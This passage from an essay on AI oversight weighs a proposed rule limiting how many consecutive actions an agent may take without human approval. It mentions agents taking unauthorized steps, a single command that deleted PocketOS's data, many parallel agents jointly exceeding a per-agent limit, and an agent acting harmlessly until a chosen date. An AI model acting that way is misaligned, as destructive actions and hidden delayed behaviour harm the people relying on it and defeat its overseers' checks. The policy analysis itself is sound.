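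In its simplest form, his rule lets agents take T actions in a row if experience shows that sequences of up to T − 1 actions have very low risk. Regulators could allow 10 actions, study the results, then allow 11 if the risk was very low. They wouldn't need to measure the state of the world, which is nearly impossible when an agent works across the internet.

Longer tasks are more dangerous because small risks add up over an agent's actions, as they do over years. An agent with a 1-in-10,000 chance of doing something unauthorized at each step would probably do so at least once in 10,000 steps.

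Limiting the number of actions also has problems. A single command deleted PocketOS's data, and deleting a file is often reasonable. One action can also start a program that performs thousands of others. Osogami objects that a limit on computing in use could miss many agents working in parallel, but so could a limit on the length of each agent's sequence of actions. A thousand agents that each take 50 actions might together do what the rule forbids one agent to do.

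The evidence would also be slow to collect, because a regulator would need tens of thousands of flawless sequences of each length to show that failures were very rare. Even then, the evidence would apply later only if agents kept behaving the same way, and Osogami himself warns that an agent could act harmlessly until a chosen date.

Companies would have a strong incentive to resist the rule, because every check by a person takes time. A regulator could reduce the delay by matching the limit to the agent's permissions. An agent that can only read public documents might safely take thousands of steps alone, while one that can move money or open a circuit breaker might need a person's approval every few steps.
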